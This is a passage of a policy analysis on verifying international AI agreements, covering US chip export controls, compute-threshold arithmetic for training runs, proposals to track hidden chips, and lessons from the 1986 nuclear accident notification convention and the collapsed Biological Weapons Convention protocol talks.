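
To keep its supply of chips, a government may help the exporting state check how they are used. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the day after the rule came out that his government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore were using advanced chips and could help American officials check. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that such a check had already taken place in June 2025, at a data centre company called Megaspeed. Few governments have let foreign officials inspect AI infrastructure on their territory, so this is a useful precedent for verifying an agreement on AI.

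Such checks can miss diverted hardware. Authorities still suspect Megaspeed of diverting technology to China, and in November 2026 Washington blacklisted several entities connected with it. In another case, smugglers used hairdryers to loosen the serial-number labels on genuine Nvidia servers and put them on dummy machines, according to an American indictment described in Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). An inspector who read only the labels would have counted every server as present. Sales records can also mislead. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1% of the chips were in use there.

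Malaysia has less information than Singapore. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament in early December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, in The Business Times, reports that he had asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers so that customs officers could register the equipment and notice if anyone shipped it elsewhere. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

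Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, could fill this gap with its planned provenance platform for chip shipments. If the platform recorded every transfer up to the chips' final data centre, Malaysian customs could check shipments against its records. Records that ended at the border would be little help with rented capacity or servers moved after import. The platform's usefulness would also depend heavily on whether all members could read the records or only the United States could.

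Members are currently required to share little information with each other because the group's founding declaration is not binding. Many partners hope to keep their access to American technology, and those that do will probably agree to share shipping records. The platform would be fairer if the United States also recorded the chips it keeps at home, but a system for tracing exports gives it no reason to.

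### From chips to training operations

Researchers who design international agreements on AI are drawn to chips because governments can count them and very few suppliers make the most advanced ones. By contrast, governments have argued for years over what an AI incident is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines used to print them. Inspectors at a handful of factories could in principle record every new AI chip before it ships.

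A count of chips also gives an estimate of how large a model their owner could train. The calculation is:

> training operations = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a company declares 200 H100s, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and says it will use them for 100 days at 50% utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the company can perform about 8.6 × 10²³ operations (200 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 8.64 million).

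Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The declared run would be legal with approval, but two small lies would change that.

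| What the company really does | Chips | Utilisation | Operations in 100 days | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its declaration | 200 | 50% | 8.6 × 10²³ | Legal with approval |
| Adds an undeclared cluster of 100 chips | 300 | 50% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Uses the declared chips more efficiently | 200 | 60% | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

Better records of chip sales might expose the hidden cluster. They would not expose the higher utilisation, because the number of chips is correct. A government that wanted to catch it would have to observe the chips at work, which is far more intrusive than keeping a register. (The example assumes that both clusters work on the same model. If they trained separate models, neither run would exceed the limit.)

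The American rule is lenient by comparison. By the same arithmetic, 750 H100s at 50% utilisation would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 31 days. In about four months, they would perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model from 2025. A Chinese company could rent that many chips in a large foreign data centre without triggering the new licence requirement for remote access. The American limit applies to speed, so a customer can train a bigger model by renting for longer. The limit may still hold back a company that wants to match the newest American models, since these need far more computing power and developers can't wait years for a training run to finish.

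### A draft agreement and a comparison of eight

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Governments would find existing chips through mandatory reports, supply chain records, intelligence, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would allow no more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept together outside a monitored facility.

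The proposed limit is so low that companies could not have trained DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone could download in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these could let developers make more capable models without more chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that inspections might leak sensitive information.

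They therefore propose reaching the full agreement in stages. A first step could be as modest as governments voluntarily disclosing how many chips their companies own, before anyone agrees to inspections or limits. The declared numbers would then be checked against the sales records of the few chip manufacturers. But these numbers would be least reliable for the chips that matter most, since a government planning a secret project would leave out the chips meant for it and declare the rest accurately.

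The draft also has a gap at the lower end. At the speed and utilisation in the example, a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would take almost four years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach 10²², where approval becomes compulsory. Below the ban, the agreement would therefore depend heavily on owners of small clusters asking for permission.

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, compared how eight such proposals, including this one, would track new chips, find existing ones and stop the owners of monitored chips from breaking the rules. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where chips are. Five would have companies report how they use computing power. Only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement, which is close to the main concern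 of the American rule. The proposals focus more on chips already under supervision than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones.

Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Epoch AI, a research group, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China. Most of the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies or to owners it could not identify. Epoch has matched 15% of all the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about ten megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A ten-megawatt data centre could pass the example's 10²⁴ limit in just over two days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden capacity becomes impossible to find reliably as the computing power needed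 for a violation falls.

They found, more optimistically, that governments could reliably track new chips and supervise declared ones. But they considered only whether the checks are technically possible, leaving out law, commerce and sovereignty. A Chinese inspector's visit to an American data centre, for example, would be technically easy but could still be blocked on any of those grounds.

Some of the necessary checks already exist. Exporters keep sales records, data centres screen customers, satellites photograph large sites, and American officials have inspected at least one company in Singapore. Other checks are still proposals. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to develop tamper-resistant devices on chips that could show whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one. Cryptographic proofs of what a company trained, and methods for repeating part of a declared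 run to check it, would also have to work reliably at the scale of a frontier data centre before a government would rely on them for its security. Until then, the fallback is to give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips or, if doubts remain, to turn off the power. Today's checks are therefore much better suited to supporting a register of chips than a limit on how their owners use them.

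### Whether controls buy disclosure or discourage it

When buyers report on their chips, they help the seller decide which buyers to refuse. For example, a data centre in Germany can normally buy advanced American chips without a licence. But suppose it rents more computing power than the rule's limit to a company whose parent is in China. If it tells its American supplier, the supplier needs a licence for the next delivery, which the bureau grants or refuses case by case. If it conceals the parent company, the delivery may go ahead. There is no equivalent of the limited immunity in American aviation. A company can lose its supply of chips by answering honestly, so the answers Washington most wants will be the least complete.

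The problem is worse for China. A declaration of every advanced chip in the country would show how many had arrived despite the controls, and perhaps by which routes. That would help American investigators close those routes. Companies elsewhere have a similar reason to hide Chinese chips, because the May 2025 guidance warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors could violate American export rules. A full international register would have to include these chips.

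Still, the controls give Washington leverage over countries that can get chips. Singapore offers inspections, Malaysia is introducing its own disclosure rules, and the Emirates accepted a list of approved buyers. None of these governments had much interest in reporting computing power for its own sake, and Washington probably couldn't get as much through the G20. Scher and colleagues would similarly offer access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining their agreement.

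Chip exports give the United States little leverage over China, because it generally presumes that it will deny advanced chips to Chinese companies, which leaves China little to gain by accepting conditions. Officials make a small exception for some less powerful chips, which they consider case by case, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Washington could offer more of these in exchange for reports on where they go and how their owners use them. But American officials have said that export controls are not open to negotiation, which would rule out such an exchange.

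The controls may eventually pressure China into trading information for computing power, as their supporters could argue, but only if Beijing believes that disclosure would lead to more chips. The November rule gave it reason to expect fewer, because Chinese companies had found what looked like a legal way to use American chips abroad, and Washington restricted it once the scale became clear. Each chip that China makes for itself also reduces American leverage and adds to the stock that no American exporter can report.

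The evidence therefore supports the leverage argument for Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates, and the opposing argument for China. This is a problem for the draft agreements, which need China's participation most. Scher and colleagues avoid it in theory by making China a joint leader of the coalition, so that the two countries would aim export controls at outsiders instead of each other. That would be a much larger concession by Washington than agreeing to share data.

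A smaller change would be to promise that nobody will use a declaration as evidence for a new restriction, much as the invented clause on break-ins protects a company that reports one. An independent body could hold the numbers and tell each government only whether the other's total was consistent with manufacturers' records. China would have more reason to declare its chips on those terms. But if some of the chips were smuggled, the United States would in effect have to tolerate them, and few politicians in Washington would defend that so soon after the Nvidia scandal.

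## Two older negotiations with known outcomes: nuclear accidents and biological weapons

Long before anyone asked governments to declare their AI chips, they were reluctant to disclose facts that a rival could use. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, they agreed to warn one another of nuclear accidents. From 1995 to 2001 they tried and failed to add declarations and inspections to the treaty that bans biological weapons. The nuclear agreement is the closest precedent for incident reporting between states. The biological weapons talks are closer to evaluation access, because foreign inspectors would have entered laboratories and factories, many of them private.

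### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose it. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for a group of government experts to draft an agreement. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and wrote one convention on notification and another on emergency aid. The agency's members adopted both by consensus on 26 September, and 50 countries signed immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and it did so on 27 October.

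The drafters based the convention on voluntary guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents, which the IAEA had published in 1984 and Soviet experts had helped to write. Governments with nuclear industries also had a commercial reason to agree. Italy's expert said his government would find it difficult to keep developing nuclear power without public support, and many delegations hoped the agreements would restore public confidence.

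The convention covers all seven elements of a reporting commitment, some of them vaguely. The table follows the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

| Element | In the 1986 convention |
|---|---|
| Who reports | The state responsible for the facility, even if a private company runs it |
| Trigger | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state |
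| To whom | The states that are or may be affected, and the IAEA, which informs others |
| How soon | "Forthwith", with details to follow "promptly" |
| Content | Time, place, facility, cause, the amount and type of material released, weather, monitoring results, protective measures, and how the release is likely to develop |
| Confidentiality | Recipients may use the information freely unless the reporting state gives it in confidence |
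| Consequence | No penalty; disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out of both |

Each state must also name a contact point that is always available. The reporting state has to supply only the details it has at the time, and updates them later.

### Who decides that an accident is serious

The convention leaves the notification threshold largely to the state that had the accident, which has to judge whether the release could cross a border and whether it "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on this point. Switzerland's expert, with Italy and Austria, had proposed that a state should also notify others once it took emergency measures to protect its own population. He also wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define "radiological safety significance", because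 European countries had interpreted radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl. In September, the Netherlands similarly proposed voluntary reports of any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. The conference referred such proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

The Swiss trigger would probably have led to an earlier warning about Chernobyl. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said his government had delayed because it did not understand the scale of the accident or realise that contamination would leave the country. If that was true, the convention's trigger would not have produced an earlier warning. But Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on 27 April, a day before they announced the accident, and under the Swiss proposal the evacuation alone would have obliged them to tell other countries.

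The longest argument was about nuclear weapons. India, Argentina, France, Greece, Iran, Japan and Spain wanted the convention to cover every nuclear accident with serious effects abroad. The American expert objected on national security grounds and said weapons accidents were not a significant enough hazard. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report. Iran had threatened to block the text. On the last day the chairman presented a compromise, Article 3, which says that states "may notify" others of accidents not covered by the main duty to notify. The American expert told the meeting that until the previous day his instructions had been to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons. By the signing, all five recognised nuclear powers had pledged to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour.

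The convention does cover military reactors, because it applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located". The Swiss expert called this the first multilateral coverage of military nuclear facilities. France's expert had wanted weapons included too, but said his government believed a state could still withhold information if disclosing it endangered national security. The text has no such exception, so France was in effect claiming one for itself.

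Few later accidents have tested the convention. When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan informed the IAEA the same day, though South Korea complained the following month that nobody had warned it before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea. Fukushima was already world news, but in autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 with no known accident to explain it. French and German authorities placed the probable source in or near the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government notified the IAEA of one. The concentrations in Europe were too low to endanger anyone's health, so even a government that had caused the release could have argued that it was not required to report it.

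### Twenty-one ways to look for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. In 1991, after the Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme, many governments wanted to correct this. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) reports that the United States blocked negotiations because it did not believe an international body could verify compliance. As a compromise, it accepted a group of government experts known as VEREX, short for "verification experts".

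The experts were to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint" only. They looked for ways to tell whether a state was making or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that had no peaceful justification, or equipment for using them as weapons. They had to judge each measure by what information it would provide, whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, how much money and staff it would require, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets. Their mandate did not include recommending an inspection system.

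In four sessions in 1992 and 1993, the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts assessed 21 measures for checking whether states were complying with the convention, ranging from surveys of scientific publications and satellite images to interviews with staff, laboratory samples and permanent monitors. The group's *Report* (1993) concluded that no single measure could reliably determine compliance. Combinations were more promising. For example, if satellite images showed a new building, inspectors could compare it with what the state had declared about the site. The experts tried out five combinations as illustrations and found that some improved on the separate measures, while others added to their weaknesses. They agreed that some of the measures would strengthen the convention.

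The experts also had a little practical evidence on whether inspections would expose trade secrets. Canada and the Netherlands had held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that inspectors had not compromised commercial secrets. These were friendly exercises run by governments that wanted to know whether inspections could work, so they are weaker evidence for how a visit by officials from a hostile state or a competitor's home country would go. The experts left the protection of secrets for later. They also did not settle which agents, and in what quantities, should count as suspicious, though one of their papers described agreed lists as a prerequisite for many of the measures.

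Ward, who was deputy head of the US delegation to the later talks, calls the experts' results "vague and inconclusive". That is harsh, since the experts had said fairly clearly what each measure could and could not do. But supporters could quote the report's statement that some measures would help, and sceptics its statement that none was reliable by itself.

### A mandate with something for everyone

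Political negotiators took over in September 1994, when 79 parties to the convention met in Geneva. The BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994), an unofficial paper from the chairman of the conference's main committee, described the meeting as the first opportunity to combine political considerations with the experts' report. The United States still doubted that anyone could verify compliance, but under President Clinton it had come to think that more openness could deter violations.

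The conference agreed by consensus to negotiate a protocol (a legally binding addition to the convention) on four subjects. Western countries mainly wanted measures to promote compliance, such as declarations and visits. Another subject was strengthening the existing voluntary declarations. Russia insisted on definitions, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, insisted on help with peaceful biology under Article X of the convention. Russia also proposed quantities below which a laboratory would be presumed innocent. Ward, an American official, believes it did so to protect its own illegal programme, but this is an inference about a rival country.

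The negotiating body, called the Ad Hoc Group, held 24 sessions from 1995 to 2001. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, counted more than 1,200 pairs of square brackets in the last version of its working draft. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, then wrote a compromise text of about 210 pages and presented it in March 2001. It provided for declarations of certain facilities, visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations.

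Western governments were divided too. The European Union wanted a system like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with broad declarations and random inspections to check them. Ward describes a struggle within the US government from 1995 to 2000 between officials who shared this view and others who thought biology needed a much more modest system. During those years, the United States could hardly lead the negotiation.

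### Why the United States said no

On 25 July 2001, six months into George W. Bush's presidency, the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the compromise text. He explained in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) that the first difficulty was detection. Chemical weapons require certain ingredients, and only a limited number of recognisable plants make them, so inspectors can visit every plant. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be used for weapons, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites. The protocol would cover only a small selection of these sites, and inspectors would visit only a small selection of the sites covered.

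Suppose a hypothetical country has 10,000 relevant laboratories, declares 500 of them and receives random visits to five of these a year. If the laboratory with the illegal programme is as likely as any other to be on the list, inspectors have a one in 2,000 chance of visiting it in a given year (500/10,000 × 5/500). A cheating government would also try to keep that laboratory off the list. The calculation leaves out investigations of specific suspicions, which would not depend on chance, but a government would need some evidence before it could request one.

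Mahley also said that visits would endanger commercial secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons. Inspectors might infer the size of a company's market from its factory's capacity, for instance, or learn from the layout of its equipment why it was more efficient than its competitors. This is compatible with his claim that visits would find almost nothing, because a cheating government would do its illegal work away from the sites where honest companies showed inspectors their real production lines.

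The American pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries had pressed the same concern. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, who thought chemical companies had accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" about their role in chemical weapons. Biotechnology companies felt no such guilt, and the trial inspections had not reassured them. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments".

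### The dispute over the Australia Group

The Australia Group is an informal group of mostly Western countries that coordinate their export controls on materials and equipment useful for chemical or biological weapons. Many developing countries considered these controls discriminatory and argued that rich countries were breaking the promise in Article X of the convention, which calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. They wanted better access to technology in return for accepting inspections.

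China, India, Iran and Pakistan led this effort. Under their proposals, a state would have to approve an export whenever the buyer's government gave assurances of peaceful use. If the exporting state refused, the buyer could appeal to a panel of independent experts, whose decision would be binding. The parties would also have to give up existing export control groups, which meant the Australia Group.

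Western governments refused all of this. Suppose Germany refused to sell a fermenter to a foreign laboratory because it had secret information that the laboratory was working on weapons. To win before the panel, Germany would have had to show its evidence, perhaps exposing the informant who supplied it. Mahley said any attempt to weaken export controls was "flatly unacceptable" and that he could not see why countries should be paid to accept measures that made them safer. Developing countries replied, as China put it in May 2001, that the protocol needed a "balance between preventing proliferation and promoting development".

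It is harder to say how much this dispute contributed to the collapse. Ward maintains that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection. Tóth's text had left out most of the demands on export controls. On 4 May 2001, China, Iran, Pakistan and four other countries asked to return to the old draft with its thousand brackets, and Iran said there would be no protocol until the export question was resolved. Ward expected a "train wreck". But he had left the delegation in February, and Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* reported that the same session ended in applause and "some sense of accomplishment".

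In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger cite an official close to the talks who said that by July the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol. This suggests that the opponents of export controls were ready to compromise. The evidence is weakened, however, by a suspicion among some diplomats, reported by the Acronym Institute, that others had rushed to endorse the text to score "cheap points" because they expected the United States to reject it anyway. We therefore don't know what Iran or China would have done if only their own agreement had been missing.

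The best evidence is Mahley's statement to the meeting, on behalf of the United States, that no change to the text could make the inspections achieve their purpose. If he meant it, the United States would have refused even without the developing countries' demands on exports. The difficulty of detection was therefore a sufficient reason by itself, and the United States also feared that inspections would expose secrets, so it did not think a small benefit was worth the risk. The export dispute took up years of negotiation and might have prevented agreement later, but it did not cause the rejection in July.

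But detection was no harder in July 2001 than it had been under Clinton. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's biological weapons policy, wrote that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, claimed the opposite. Both had a record to defend, but if Harris was right, how much uncertainty the United States would accept depended on who was president.

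*BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen, 2001) reported that the other governments chose not to finish the protocol without the United States. They could not adopt a final report because they disagreed over whether it should blame Washington. In 2022 the convention's members set up a new working group, whose topics again include both verification and cooperation under Article X, according to *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025). UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, asked four experts what "verification" of the convention means, and they still gave different answers.

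### Where the experts stopped

The experts in Vienna could agree on a treaty because they had instructions from their governments, and the American expert could get new ones overnight. In the terms used for AI talks, these experts were partly political negotiators. The VEREX experts also came from governments, but they could only describe and assess. By the time anyone had the authority to bargain over their findings, a year had passed and Russia and the developing countries had added subjects of their own.

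Both groups did well on questions of measurement and method, but neither agreed on the numbers that would have made a government act. In Vienna, the experts agreed that a report should include the height at which radioactive material entered the air, which helps a neighbour predict where it will fall. In Geneva, the VEREX experts agreed on what an inspector could learn from a sample. But the Vienna experts never said how much radiation was "significant", although this looks like a technical question, and Sweden's expert suggested that neighbours could set precise levels in separate agreements. The VEREX experts didn't settle how much of which agent was suspicious. Such thresholds determine when a government has to make an embarrassing report or open a laboratory to inspectors, so more technical work would probably not have been enough to produce agreement.

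### How far the comparison with AI holds

The nuclear convention makes governments responsible for reporting accidents at private companies. This works because governments license nuclear plants and usually hear about accidents from the operators. No federal law obliged OpenAI to tell the US government about the Medicare breach, and even if the government had known, it could have decided that an intrusion in which no patient records were stolen was not "significant" for Australia. A good AI treaty would need domestic reporting rules and a reporting trigger that, like the one in the Swiss proposal, depends less on the reporting state's opinion.

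Inspecting the companies that build frontier models would be easier than inspecting biological sites, because there are only a few such companies, compared with tens of thousands of sites, and government testers already examine some of their models. Mahley's argument about random visits therefore applies poorly to these companies, but much better to the many unknown users of open-weight models. The concern about secrets carries over almost unchanged, since a developer may lose more from having its model copied than a drug company would from inspectors seeing its equipment.

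AI activity is also harder to detect than a nuclear accident, though in some ways easier to detect than a weapons laboratory. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow said anything, which limited what the Soviet government could gain from silence. The victim of an AI break-in may not know which country it came from. A biological weapons programme could fit into a single room, according to Ward, whereas training a frontier model takes a large data centre that satellites can find. Running a trained model can require far less equipment, so the comparison with biological weapons fits the misuse of models better than their development.

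AI changes faster than reactors or biology, which is a problem for both precedents. Reactors change slowly, and the 1986 list of what to report is still usable. Biology was changing quickly enough in 2001 for the United States to oppose fixed definitions. Even at the slower of the rates estimated by the UN's scientific panel, the capacity of AI agents would double about 11 times during a negotiation of six and a half years. Negotiators could put the general duty in a treaty and the technical details in an annex that is easier to revise, but somebody would then need the authority to revise it.

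AI has had no accident comparable to Chernobyl. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. His proposal assumes that governments willing to limit AI would feel the same way about it, partly because leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing AI's risks to those of nuclear war. The signatories do not speak for their governments, and in the 2024 Geneva talks the Chinese side reportedly treated loss of control as an academic subject.

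A disaster might change that, but the resulting agreement may be modest, as it was after Chernobyl. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, called the notification convention "the common denominator that was achievable today". It required no inspections and did not cover weapons. Governments could agree on it quickly because they already had guidelines and an agency to which both superpowers belonged. For AI, the OECD's framework for describing incidents could serve as the guidelines, but there is no equivalent agency, since China belongs to neither the OECD nor the network of AI safety institutes.
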